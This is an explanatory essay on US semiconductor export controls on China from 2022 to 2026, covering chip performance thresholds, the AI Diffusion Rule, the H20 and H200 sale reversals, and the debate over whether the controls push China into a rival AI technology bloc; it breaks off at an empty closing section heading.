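# Semiconductor export controls and the rise of rival AI technology blocs

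## The October 2022 and October 2023 chip controls and what they were meant to do

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips, which companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models, and of the machines that make those chips. The restrictions are export controls, rules that require a government licence before a product, or the know-how behind it, can leave a country or change hands abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them.

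The main criticism of these controls is that they push China and other countries into a separate AI technology bloc. The main defense is that they preserve a US lead large enough to leave time for safety work. Both could be true, since the lead might last for some years while the loss of American supplies spurs the growth of a rival that eventually ends it. The value of the controls therefore depends largely on how long the lead lasts.

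An AI technology bloc is a group of countries whose AI depends on one side's chips, cloud services and models, and which cannot or will not use the other side's. It has three layers: chips and chipmaking machines at the bottom, cloud services that rent out computing from data centres in the middle, and models at the top. A company could combine layers from different blocs. For example, a company in Jakarta that ran a Chinese model on American chips would not fully belong to either bloc. A safety margin is a lead over rivals long enough that the leader can slow down for safety work without being overtaken. Having more chips than China is not enough for a safety margin, because the leader must also be willing to give up some of its lead to slow down.

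### Why chips are a point of control

AI chips are easier to control than software, which crosses borders in minutes, because they are physical objects and only a few companies can supply each step of their production. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is the main defender of the controls and previously worked on AI strategy at the US Defense Department. In *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, Allen (2023) told a congressional commission that two American designers, Nvidia and AMD, held 95 percent of China's market for graphics processors, the type of chip that trains most AI models. Nvidia's position rests partly on its programming software, CUDA, because customers who leave Nvidia have to solve many hard software problems that CUDA already handles for free.

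Designing a chip also takes specialised software, and three companies with their main operations in the United States lead that market. Very few manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, can make the most advanced designs. Their machines come mostly from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Chinese officials understood this dependence on foreign suppliers well before 2022. Allen told the commission that in 2018 a government-run newspaper published a list of 35 "chokepoint" technologies that foreigners could cut off, seven of which concerned chips or chipmaking.

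### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its first China-wide rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October 2022. The rule restricts chips, chipmaking machines, the work of Americans, and goods that foreigners make with American technology.

A chip needed a licence for China only if it met two conditions. First, the number of trillions of operations it could perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (how many binary digits each number occupies), had to be at least 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits reaches this threshold exactly, as does one that performs 600 trillion at 8 bits. BIS later named this measure total processing performance, or TPP. Second, the chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

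Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for AI training at the time, performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992 and its link runs at 600 gigabytes per second, so the chip met both conditions. BIS included the link test because training a large model takes many chips working together in a data centre. A powerful games console chip, which works alone, could still go to China. BIS announced a presumption of denial for chips that met both conditions, meaning it would normally refuse the licence.

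The limits on chipmaking machines depended on the type of chip a factory made. They covered logic chips, which do the calculating, at the 16- and 14-nanometre generations and anything more advanced (a smaller number means a newer generation). They also covered short-term memory at 18 nanometres or below and storage memory with 128 layers or more. BIS restricted the most advanced machines for all of China. If a Chinese factory already made chips this advanced, BIS required a licence for any item under US export jurisdiction, including older tools and spare parts. BIS reviewed licence applications for foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of South Korean firms, case by case.

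US citizens, residents and companies also needed a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China, even when the equipment contained nothing American. "Support" covered shipping, servicing and arranging for others to ship. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, an early assessment of the rule, reported that ASML had told its US staff to stop serving Chinese customers, and that at least 43 senior executives at Chinese chip firms were US citizens who might have to choose between their jobs and their citizenship.

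The fourth restriction used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods that foreigners make with US technology. The version for AI chips covers a foreign-made chip that meets the performance limits if the seller knows that the chip, or a computer containing it, is going to China. The chip must also be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022), from another Washington think tank, explains that partial use of American production equipment is enough. Since every advanced factory uses some, a Taiwanese manufacturer could no longer make a high-end AI chip for a Chinese designer without US permission. BIS applied a broader version of the rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, the register of foreign parties that face special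 licence requirements. They included supercomputing centres, universities and AI companies such as SenseTime.

BIS justified the controls on military and human rights grounds, citing nuclear weapons design, missile testing, faster military decision-making and the surveillance of citizens. The White House had a wider aim. Three weeks before the rule, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, had named computing, including AI, as one of three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade. *A Seismic Shift* quotes him rejecting the older policy of staying a couple of generations ahead of China and saying that in advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." Neither BIS nor Sullivan gave time for AI safety work as a reason. A lead might still provide that time, but officials in 2022 did not design the controls to do so.

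### Allen's four aims, and the objection that the controls defeat themselves

Allen's CSIS paper *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published four days after the announcement, became the best-known reading of the policy. It identified four linked aims, each meant to block China's way around the one before. The first was to stop selling China high-end AI chips. The second was to keep China from designing its own, by withholding design software and barring outside factories from making the chips it designed. The third was to keep China from making chips at home, by withholding the manufacturing equipment. The fourth was to withhold the American components China would use to build that equipment itself. In his 2023 testimony, Allen added a fifth aim, to stop China from replacing American technology with that of US allies.

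Allen called the policy a landmark and contrasted it with earlier controls. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres but still allowed commercial sales. Shell companies kept buying the banned chips, and the military's new supercomputers still ran on them. Allen thought it unrealistic to separate military from commercial buyers under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties commercial technology firms closely to the armed forces. The 2022 rule applied to the whole country instead.

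Allen also thought the controls were more ambitious than earlier policy, which had let China advance as long as it stayed behind. Washington was now trying to push some Chinese firms backwards. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had reached mass production at 14 nanometres only in 2022, eight years after Intel. In Allen's view, the United States was trying to close that production line by cutting off even the older equipment it used. His later CSIS essay, *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, described the controls as a reversal of more than 25 years of trade and technology policy, though "not a policy of decoupling (yet)". The rule affected only a small share of the world chip market, but Allen expected officials to keep the thresholds fixed while the rest of the industry advanced, so that the gap would grow each year.

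Chinese chip designers had struggled to win customers because Nvidia's products were better, and without customers they could not afford to improve. Critics were already arguing that a ban on Nvidia's best chips would give them those customers, hurting Chinese data centres for a few years but leaving China with a stronger chip industry than it would otherwise have had. Sam Bresnick and Nathaniel Sher made a related argument about older chipmaking equipment in ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022), three weeks before the October rule. They noted that SMIC had just produced 7-nanometre chips with tools meant for 14 nanometres. They argued that broad bans would damage American suppliers without doing much to stop Chinese innovation, and that the United States would do better to push its own technology forward.

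Allen accepted the reasoning as applied to a ban on chips alone. He answered that the other three aims exist to address this problem, because new customers are of little use to a Chinese designer who has no factory able to make the product. This is a good reply if the machines are out of reach, but people in the industry doubted that they would stay so. *A Seismic Shift* cites ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, who said in 2021 that export controls would drive China to do everything itself within 15 years. Tudor Brown, a former SMIC director, expected a delay of "two to five years, not 10." Neither man denied that the controls would slow China down. A delay of two to five years would be very valuable if the dangerous stage of AI development fell within it, but of little use if that stage came later.

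The reply also holds only if the controls work as written. In an interview with The Wire China in late 2023, Allen was much less satisfied with them than he had been a year earlier. He could see the logic of selling China almost nothing, or of selling it nearly everything to maximise American revenue and research. But he could not defend announcing an intent to hold China back while still selling it the tools to replace American suppliers. He called that "the worst of all possible worlds" and thought the original October 2022 controls had come close to it in practice.

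### From the A800 to the H20

The clearest example of a leak was the A800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It had the same processing power as the A100 but a link slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. Its TPP of 4,992 was above the 2022 rule's limit of 4,800, but the rule covered only chips that also had a fast link, so the A800 needed no licence. Nvidia also slowed the link on its next chip, the H100, and sold that version as the H800. Allen said that the slower links did not seem to hinder Chinese AI developers much, and the Chinese internet company Tencent reported having enough of these chips for several years.

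The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded on 17 October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the link test. That change alone was enough to bring the A800 and H800 under the controls. The rule also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors. Together, the two measures define an upper and a lower tier for data-centre chips.

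| Tier | TPP | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any | licence, presumption of denial |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, presumption of denial |
| Lower | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | notice to BIS, which can refuse |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | notice to BIS, which can refuse |

The density threshold is meant to stop buyers from assembling many small chips into the equivalent of one forbidden chip. Suppose a company divided the A100, which covers about 826 square millimetres, into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But each would also have a third of the area, so the density would stay at about 6.0 and all three would fall in the upper tier. Dividing it into four would avoid the controls, since each chip would have a TPP of 1,248, below the floor of 1,600, but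 the buyer would then have to connect four times as many chips. A designer can also lower the density by spreading the same performance over more silicon, which makes the chip more expensive to produce.

Sellers of lower-tier chips must notify BIS before exporting and wait up to 25 days while officials decide whether to object. Consumer chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt, and the most powerful gaming chips need only the notice.

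Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, around these numbers. The H20 performs about 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 2,368, and its density is about 2.9. It therefore falls just short of the first lower-tier test, which requires a TPP of at least 2,400, and the second, which requires a density of at least 3.2. In the Wire China interview, Allen placed the H20 in the "gray zone", where BIS could review and block each sale. But the published thresholds put it just below that zone, so Nvidia could sell it without notifying BIS until Washington banned the chip, a decision it later reversed. Allen also argued, more convincingly, that the new rule had an effect even though Nvidia kept selling, because the H20 was a weaker processor than the H800.

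### More countries, Chinese parents and the first allied controls

In October 2022 Allen warned that the rule covered an American company's data centre in China but not a Chinese company's data centre in India. He said Chinese cloud firms could order 10 percent more chips than they needed for dozens of foreign sites and smuggle the surplus into China. A year later BIS cited reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad.

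The 2023 rule made two changes in response. First, according to *BIS Expands October 2022 Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, it extended the licence requirement for chips to some 40 more countries with a heightened risk of diversion, in which controlled chips reach a forbidden user through a permitted buyer or country. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg counted 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS would presume denial of licences for these countries and Macau, but approval for most buyers in the other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Second, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country now needed a licence for controlled chips anywhere in the world. Companies could still rent time on somebody else's chips, and BIS only asked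 cloud providers for comments on how it might regulate that.

The United States also had to restrict chipmaking machines, which it could not do effectively on its own for long. Officials admitted in October 2022 that they had no commitments from allies and that unilateral controls would lose effectiveness over time. A Chinese factory that could not buy an American machine might buy a Japanese or Dutch one. In early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict advanced chipmaking equipment, and their rules took effect that summer and autumn. This was the first time allies had aligned their own controls with the October 2022 policy. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the American controls with a companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). According to Allen, the rule's new standard for American content effectively blocked Dutch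 sales of immersion lithography machines, which SMIC would need to expand production at 7 nanometres.

Spare parts were harder to control than whole machines. The 2022 policy was based on the assumption that SMIC's advanced lines would falter without American parts and servicing. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC chip, and Allen conceded that SMIC had kept its factory running and even made progress. He noted that a lithography machine is easy to trace to one building, but parts pass through distributors, and South Korea, an important source of parts, had not joined the controls. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips, and to 24 more types of chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 entities to the Entity List.

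## From the AI Diffusion Rule to the H20 and H200 reversals

On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule reached far beyond China and sorted countries into three groups. Exporters could ship AI chips without a licence to 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, still faced a presumption of denial. The remaining 120 or so countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Saudi Arabia, formed a middle group. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain, BIS would presume approval for a middle-group country until its total reached a fixed allocation, and refuse licences after that.

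The standard cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP per country, or roughly 50,000 H100s. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its cap. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year, needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

Trusted data centre operators could deploy more chips by becoming "validated end-users". A company based in the United States or a close ally could apply for universal status, a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI compute in the United States and the allied group, and could place no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country. A company based in the middle group could apply for national status,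 which covered specified sites and allowed up to about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027. Both kinds of operator had to meet security standards.

The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needed to run it. Companies would need authorisation to export the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps them private) if its training took 10^26 operations or more. About 8,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would take a year to do that many operations. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could still move such weights to most places under security conditions. Open models were exempt, as was any closed model weaker than the best open one, so the control would have loosened as open models improved.

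The AI Diffusion Rule came closer than any earlier US rule to dividing the world into AI technology blocs by law. It ranked every country by how much the US trusted it, and a company's home country determined which legal routes it could use to obtain US AI technology. But the rule restricted access only to US technology, so countries in the middle group could still buy Chinese chips and run Chinese models.

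Nvidia and Oracle publicly attacked the rule. The European Commission objected that it treated EU members differently, with ten in the allied group and seventeen, including Poland, outside it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) answered that the changes would "cultivate secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI". Officials also pointed to the exemption for small orders and the routes around the cap. That is a fair answer for a university or a hospital, but less satisfying for a government in Warsaw or Delhi that wants a national AI industry and would need Washington's permission to grow it past a fixed size.

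### A rule that BIS neither enforced nor repealed

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before then, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, would not enforce it in the meantime, and would issue a replacement "in the future", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. On the same day, BIS also discouraged other countries from using Chinese chips, warning companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked violating US export controls, with penalties that could include prison.

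The change soon showed in the size of foreign projects. Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) described a plan by Amazon's cloud division and the Saudi company Humain to deploy up to 150,000 AI chips. That is three times the standard cap for a country, although Amazon might have qualified for universal status and built much of the project anyway.

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, and that BIS should have submitted it to Congress before it could take effect. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule remained in force. It also noted that the government has five years to bring an export control case, so a company that had relied on the announcement faced some legal risk even though BIS had not changed its position.

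The 2023 licence requirement for chips sold to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies caused more practical confusion. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* traces this to January 2025, when BIS moved the requirement, for the most powerful chips only, into a section of the regulations that the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule, a seller could reasonably wonder whether H100s could now go to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia without a licence. The requirement for less powerful chips had not moved, so under that reading, weaker chips would have faced tighter controls than stronger ones.

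BIS rejected that reading in guidance of 31 May 2026. It said the requirement still applied to all controlled chips and that BIS would enforce it even against a seller who did not know the buyer had a Chinese parent. But it said that, until further notice, legitimate data centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had. Any Chinese subsidiary that had bought chips during the year of confusion could therefore probably keep using them.

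BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after saying it would. It did so in a new rule mainly about remote access to chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips and a licence exception for chip manufacturing.

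### The H20, banned and released

While the fate of the AI Diffusion Rule was unsettled, the government twice reversed its policy on the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to fall just below the 2023 thresholds. The H20 has a weak processor but fast memory, which can transfer 4,000 gigabytes per second to and from the processor, compared with 3,350 for the H100. The fast memory makes the H20 useful for inference, or running finished models, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly as it produces an answer.

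In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

The ban lasted about three months. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* traces the reversal to a trade deal in June 2025. China agreed to license exports of rare earths, metals that many American manufacturers depend on, and the United States agreed to lift several new controls and allow licensed H20 sales. Nvidia announced in mid-July that officials had promised it licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales to China,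 down from the 20 percent Trump said he had first asked for.

By then Chinese officials were discouraging purchases. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China.

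The warnings seem to have worked. Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October 2025, or roughly 4,000 chips at around $12,000 each. That was about 1 percent of its H20 sales in the quarter when the ban began. The company said large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitics and growing competition in China. The government's 15 percent share of those sales would have been $7.5 million.

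### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. In December, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the United States would receive 25 percent of the proceeds, a share Trump called a tariff.

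The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into regulation on 15 January. BIS would review license applications for China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chips fell below two limits.

| Chip or limit | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
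| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| January 2026 limit | below 21,000 | below 6,500 |

The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, with more and faster memory. Its TPP is 6.7 times that of the H20 and more than three times the 4,800 threshold at which the 2023 rule presumed that license applications would be denied. The new limits are just above the MI325X's specifications, which suggests that BIS decided which products to allow and then set the limits to fit them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

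An exporter must meet several conditions to get the more lenient review. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers. For each chip model, the total processing power sent to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers since the model's launch. The exporter must also certify that the chips are not for military use, list certain remote users, including any Chinese ones, and show that the buyer will keep forbidden users from renting time on the chips.

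An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States. BIS also kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from other countries. Since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, chips bound for China must first pass through the United States, where the government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff. Collecting the money on import may also avoid a legal problem, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

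BIS did not relax its policy for Chinese subsidiaries abroad either. A Chinese company now had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore, where American officials could have inspected it more easily.

### How many H200s reached China

The United States licensed far more H200s than China let in. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. The American allowance was up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach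 China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). If all ten companies had the same allowance, the United States had licensed up to a million chips.

Beijing's limit was much lower. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a July report that China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to use the H200 for training and to prefer Chinese chips for inference. By early November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting import approval.

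Later that month Nvidia stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, told investors the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October and had no current plans to ship more. Kress gave no reason. The 25 percent tariff on those sales would come to roughly $600 million.

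These figures are hard to reconcile. At $25,000 to $40,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys 60,000 to 96,000 H200s. That fits several companies receiving 10,000 each, but 600,000 chips would have cost at least $15 billion. Kessler's testimony makes it unlikely that many of those chips were already in Hong Kong by July. Nvidia may not have booked the stock as sales, much of it may have come through other sellers, or the two unnamed people who gave Reuters the figure may have been wrong. The best estimate is that tens of thousands of licensed H200s had entered mainland China by late 2026, a small fraction of what Washington had allowed.

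In 2026 the Chinese government did more than the American one to keep H200s out of China, but Chinese companies still wanted the chips. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, which comply with the export rules. The order was worth over $35 billion at list price.

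### Controls as bargaining chips

Critics of the reversals object both to the sales and to putting a price on them. CSIS researchers Kate Koren, Scott Kennedy, Philip Luck and Ilaria Mazzocco argue that governments used to change export controls only when a rival's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed. In 2025 the American and Chinese governments imposed controls to trade them away. In September, for example, BIS extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of Chinese companies already on its lists. China answered two weeks later with controls on rare earths that also covered foreign goods containing them, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers foreign goods made with US technology. Within weeks both sides had agreed to suspend these measures for a year. The American suspension runs from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

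The CSIS researchers think this makes it harder to persuade allies to join future controls. An ally that gives up sales to China at Washington's request may later see Washington make a deal of its own, and then it can't be sure the controls were ever meant to protect security. This is probably the most serious consequence, because the chip controls cannot work for long without Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking machines.

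The researchers also point to the brief American ban on exporting chip design software in 2025. Beijing responded by moving money to Chinese software companies, and its urgency did not fade when Washington lifted the ban a few weeks later. The episode is weaker evidence than it looks, since China had been trying to replace American technology for years and the 2022 controls had already sped up that effort.

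The administration formally replies that the sales serve national security. In the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that case-by-case review was necessary to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI, and that the conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Trump called the H20 obsolete. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, however, acknowledged the bargaining in July 2025, when he described the H20 controls as a negotiating chip. On this view, Washington allowed sales of an old product in exchange for rare earths that American industry badly needed.

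That is a reasonable defense of the H20 deal, but it is weaker for the H200, which AsiaOne says has capabilities that Chinese chips have yet to match. The administration can also point out that it later tightened the rules, in November 2026, so it could still impose new controls despite the truce. Allies would still have to guess whether those controls would remain in place after the next round of trade talks.

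## Whether the controls pushed China and other countries into a separate bloc

Critics believe the controls are speeding China toward an AI industry that no longer needs American technology. CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints*, a Georgetown University digest of the 2018 newspaper series on 35 "chokepoint" technologies, notes that Chinese firms preferred trusted foreign suppliers to untested domestic ones. Critics argue that a ban on American chips pushes those firms to buy from the domestic suppliers.

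Chipmaking also has very high fixed costs, so each extra sale helps pay for the next generation of chips. ITIF (2023), a Washington technology policy think tank, argued that controls let Chinese chipmakers grow, cut prices and put their profits into new designs, while American companies lose revenue and spend less on research. If sales to China continued, the revenue would fund American research and Chinese programmers would keep writing code for Nvidia's software.

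Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, was the best-known advocate of this view. According to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note from Rhodium Group, Huang holds that tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American compute. Huang had a commercial interest in selling to China.

But people who do not sell chips make similar arguments. Paul Triolo, a partner at a consultancy that advises companies on China, writes in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that the controls have "demonstrably accelerated" Chinese alternatives and reduced American companies' market share and leverage. He adds that the 2022 rule made American staff leave Chinese factories, so US companies now know much less about what those factories can do. One option he discusses is a sliding scale that would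 let China buy better chips as the most advanced chips improve.

Charles Wessner (2026), who like Allen writes for CSIS, takes a more moderate position in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*. He thinks controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He would keep targeted restrictions and pair them with sustained investment in American innovation.

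One weakness of the dependence argument is that Washington can use China's dependence only by threatening to cut off supply, and every such threat gives Chinese companies a reason to look for other suppliers. Some of the critics' own evidence also counts against the argument. Imran Khalid's *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) cites a US-China Business Council survey in which 82 percent of companies waiting for delayed export licences said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. This is a good argument against slow licensing, but if substitutes are so readily available, American sales were not keeping China very dependent on those products. AI chips are probably harder to replace than most of them.

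### Allen's distinction between desire and progress

Allen (2025) conceded much of the critics' case in his December 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He said the controls had made both the Chinese government and Chinese companies more eager to build up local equipment makers. But he denied that greater eagerness necessarily means faster progress, because progress also requires machines, parts and trained people, and the controls withhold all three.

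Allen's best example is technical support. Before October 2022, foreign equipment companies taught Chinese chipmakers how to get the most out of their machines, helped them plan factories and solved production problems. Industry sources told Allen that some also did contract research on advanced manufacturing for Chinese clients. The controls ended legal help of this kind for advanced factories, and later rules barred Chinese toolmakers from buying American components. A Chinese company might therefore want a domestic machine more than before but wait longer to get one. Allen concluded that the controls had both helped and hindered Chinese firms, in different ways and at different times.

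In his view, no policy the United States could announce would persuade China to stop trying to replace American technology. He asked the senators to imagine unrestricted sales of American nuclear submarines to China. China, he said, would buy them, copy them as fast as it could and keep funding its own shipyards.

The comparison works for the Chinese government but less well for Chinese companies. Only navies buy nuclear submarines, whereas companies like Alibaba and ByteDance choose chips partly on price, performance and software. The dependence argument is mostly about those companies, which might keep buying Nvidia chips for years if both governments let them.

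### The order of events from 2015 to 2022

China's drive for self-reliance began before the controls, which suggests that they did not cause it. China's government published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan with self-sufficiency goals for chips, in 2015, seven years before the October 2022 rule and three years before the first big American shock.

In April 2018, the United States barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE relied on American chips and had to suspend its main operations within weeks. Allen told the senators that Chinese leaders saw the ban as a turning point. Beijing directed local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote the chip industry. Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, said the episode had shown that even advanced mobile payments were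 not enough without microchips and operating systems.

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a leading Chinese maker of storage memory, went further and in 2019 began a campaign to remove American technology from its production. More than 800 people from the company and its suppliers worked on it full time. YMTC also formed several partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, and Allen stresses that the company acted because it feared future ones.

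The Communist Party's central office issued a broader order the same year, telling government agencies and many state-owned companies to remove all foreign technology within three years. People called it the 3-5-2 policy, after the plan to replace 30 percent of the equipment in the first year, 50 percent in the second and 20 percent in the third.

Both campaigns began about three years before the 2022 controls, a point in favour of those who defend the controls. But they also came after ZTE, and in the year the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, so they don't show that China would have acted without American pressure. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, describes self-reliance as an old strategy that gained real momentum when the United States began scrutinising Huawei. This seems right, since China already wanted its own chips and American actions from 2018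 made the goal urgent for private companies as well as the state, creating a fear that the October 2022 rule added to.

YMTC's example also suggests that lifting the controls would not undo their effect, because a company that prepared for controls before they applied to it has little reason to stop once Washington relaxes them.

Huawei's history fits the critics' argument less well, because a serious Chinese competitor appeared while Nvidia could still sell freely in China. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 AI chip in mid-2019, using TSMC's 7-nanometre process. Nvidia's first AI chip of that generation, the A100, went on sale in 2020. Huawei was preparing to profit from the 3-5-2 policy when the United States cut off its access to TSMC that year. Allen counts Apple, TSMC and Nvidia among the main beneficiaries of the cutoff.

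The critics can fairly reply that Huawei depended on a Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, for its chips, and that the cutoff forced it to help build up Chinese chip factories. But those factories have progressed slowly. Allen said in December 2025 that SMIC had been stuck at 7 nanometres for years. TSMC was making phone chips at that level for Huawei in 2018.

### Solar cells, electric cars and chips

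Allen also compared chips with industries that the United States had not restricted. It put no export controls on the machines that make solar cells, and China now dominates the production of both the cells and the machines. The Chinese company Naura is a leading domestic supplier of equipment for both solar cells and chips. According to Allen, Chinese equipment makers have succeeded more in solar mainly because chipmaking equipment is far more complex.

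Electric cars followed a similar course. Tesla began a major push into Chinese manufacturing in 2018 and worked closely with local suppliers. By late 2024, more than 95 percent of the parts in its Shanghai factory came from China, and the same suppliers were serving Tesla's Chinese competitors. Most of Tesla's early Chinese employees had reportedly moved to those competitors.

These cases show that China can overtake foreign companies without export controls to provoke it, and that a foreign company's presence can help its rivals. They don't rule out that controls speed up China's progress, since nobody knows how solar or electric cars would have developed under controls. Tesla's experience is also a poor guide to Nvidia's, because Tesla built a factory in China and trained its suppliers there, while Nvidia sells finished chips made in Taiwan. Toolmakers that send engineers into Chinese plants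 are more like Tesla.

Allen also compares segments within the chip industry. In September 2024 the equity research firm Bernstein judged that China would probably beat its Made in China 2025 targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. Allen argues that the difficulty of each segment predicts China's progress better than the severity of the controls does.

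Washington restricted chipmaking machines partly because China could not easily make them, so China's progress on them would probably look slow even if the controls had sped it up. The Bernstein comparison refutes the claim that controls always produce rapid substitution, but it does not show whether Chinese toolmakers are further ahead than they would have been without the controls.

### What happened when sales reopened

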